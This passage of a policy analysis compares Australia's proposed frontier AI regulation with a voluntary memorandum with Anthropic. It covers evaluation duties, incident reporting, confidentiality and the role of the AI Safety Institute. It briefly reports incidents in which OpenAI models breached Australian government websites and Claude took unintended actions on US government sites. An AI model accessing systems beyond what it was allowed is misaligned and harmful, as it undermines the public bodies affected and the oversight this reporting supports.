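Even if the government meets the early 2027 target, parliament still has to debate the bill, the regulator has to hire staff, and companies will probably get time to comply. Anthropic and OpenAI will release several more models before any of the duties apply, and until then Australia's access to those models depends on voluntary arrangements.

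### How the proposal compares with the memorandum

| | Memorandum with Anthropic | Plan of 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Anthropic | All frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Model access | Not mentioned | Follows from the evaluation duty, on unknown terms |
| Independent evaluation | Not mentioned, though Anthropic's own announcement promised joint evaluations | Companies must allow it |
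| Incident reporting | Not mentioned | Mandatory and rapid, with no deadline yet |
| Confidentiality | Not mentioned; officials drafted a separate deed | Not among the six duties |
| Publication | Not mentioned | Companies must publish their frameworks; test results are not among the six duties |
| Enforcement | None | A regulator with significant penalties |
| Status in December 2026 | Signed, without legal effect | Proposed |

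The proposed law is stronger than the memorandum on nearly every point. It also addresses Toby Walsh's objection that an agreement with a single company would not be enough.

Confidentiality is the main gap in both. A company that must open its models to outsiders will want to know who else might see the findings. The government will have to decide whether evaluators may publish their results, whether the regulator may pass them to other agencies, and whether a journalist could get them through a freedom of information request. If the law doesn't cover this, the companies' lawyers will settle it in private deeds, as they may already have done for Anthropic.

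A legal duty would also give developers a reason to decline a White House request like the one in September. But a company could obey the White House and not offer the model in Australia. Australian users would then lose the model, and if the duty covered only models on the Australian market, the institute would be unable to test it.

### What remains for the institute and for voluntary agreements

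The new plan removes none of the jobs that Ayres and Charlton gave Australia's AI Safety Institute in 2025. The natural division of work would be for the regulator to make demands and impose fines, and for the institute to run tests and explain the results to the regulator. The government has said only that the two would work together.

This would solve the institute's biggest problem, its lack of any right to see a model, but it would also create a new problem. British and American testers made good progress testing Anthropic's safeguards because the company gave them its own list of known weaknesses. Anthropic could do so without fear because neither institute could punish it. A company would be much less open with testers who shared an office with the people deciding its fine.

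One solution is to bar the regulator from basing a penalty on information a company volunteered to the institute, unless the company already had to report it. Aviation authorities give similar protection to pilots who report their own mistakes, because they would rather learn about the mistakes than punish the pilots.

The institute would also need more money. Its budget falls by about a quarter in 2027–28, which is probably when the first compulsory evaluations would begin. If the institute cannot run them, the work will go to private auditors or foreign institutes. The Medicare incident gave ministers a good argument for an increase, but none appeared in the accounts of the November announcement published that day.

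Voluntary agreements would still be useful for anything beyond the legal minimum. No statute is likely to require daily phone calls between a developer's engineers and government testers, or early prototypes of a filter that may never go on sale. Anthropic provided both to British and American testers. A future version of the memorandum could concentrate on this kind of work and let the law cover incident reports and basic access. It could also cover urgent needs before 2027 that don't require legislation, such as a named contact and an emergency phone number.

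### Responses to the move towards law

Anthropic and OpenAI both told the parliamentary committee on 6 October that they would welcome mandatory incident reporting, as Chronicle.lu's *OpenAI, Anthropic Tell Australia They Would Welcome Data Breach Rules* (2026) also reported. They said this five weeks before the government published its plan, so it counts as support for only one of the six duties. Independent evaluation is the most intrusive of the other five.

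Anthropic's special envoy, Jeffrey Bleich, argued that some AI risks "are no longer theoretical" and that safeguards have to advance with the technology, because AI systems increasingly handle sensitive information and important decisions. Dave Orr, the company's head of safeguards, said Anthropic had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. The committee had no way to check this. Three days later, Anthropic disclosed Claude's unintended actions on US government and other websites. This disclosure is a good argument for the reporting rule Orr supported, though it doesn't contradict his statement, which was about Australia.

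Kwon argued for regulation on the grounds that AI is powerful, so lawmakers and the public should have a say in how it develops. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in sounding cooperative, having publicly apologised a week earlier, as SBS News reported in *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had both declined to appear before a Senate hearing planned for 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026). They cited the short notice, and the Senate committee cancelled the hearing.

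Google and Microsoft also sent representatives to Australia for the inquiry, as The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026) reported. Neither company's view of the proposed duties is clear from the coverage.

The best argument against rushing into new law came from Carly Kind, Australia's privacy commissioner. She said that AI companies calling for more regulation "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already", and that cyber security rules are directly relevant to what happens inside frontier firms, according to White. If she is right, Australia could enforce some of what it wants without waiting for 2027. The government was also examining whether the Medicare breach had violated existing law. But existing law did not make OpenAI report the breach in August, and Kind's argument does not cover independent evaluation.

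Kate Chaney, Walsh and others had called for stronger safety rules before the breach. The incident strengthened their main argument, that a voluntary system works only as well as the least careful company in it. They will probably complain that the November plan is too slow, because if the bill takes even a few months to pass, the duties will start at least a year after the incident that prompted them.

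According to EconoTimes, the government argued that the rules would build trust and so attract investment, but it had published no estimate of compliance costs. The direct costs would fall on a few very large companies that could easily afford them. The rules could still hurt Australian businesses indirectly if a developer decided that a separate Australian evaluation was not worth the effort and released its models there late. Australia could reduce that risk by accepting British or American test results in place of its own, though its officials would then depend on what the foreign testers were willing to share.
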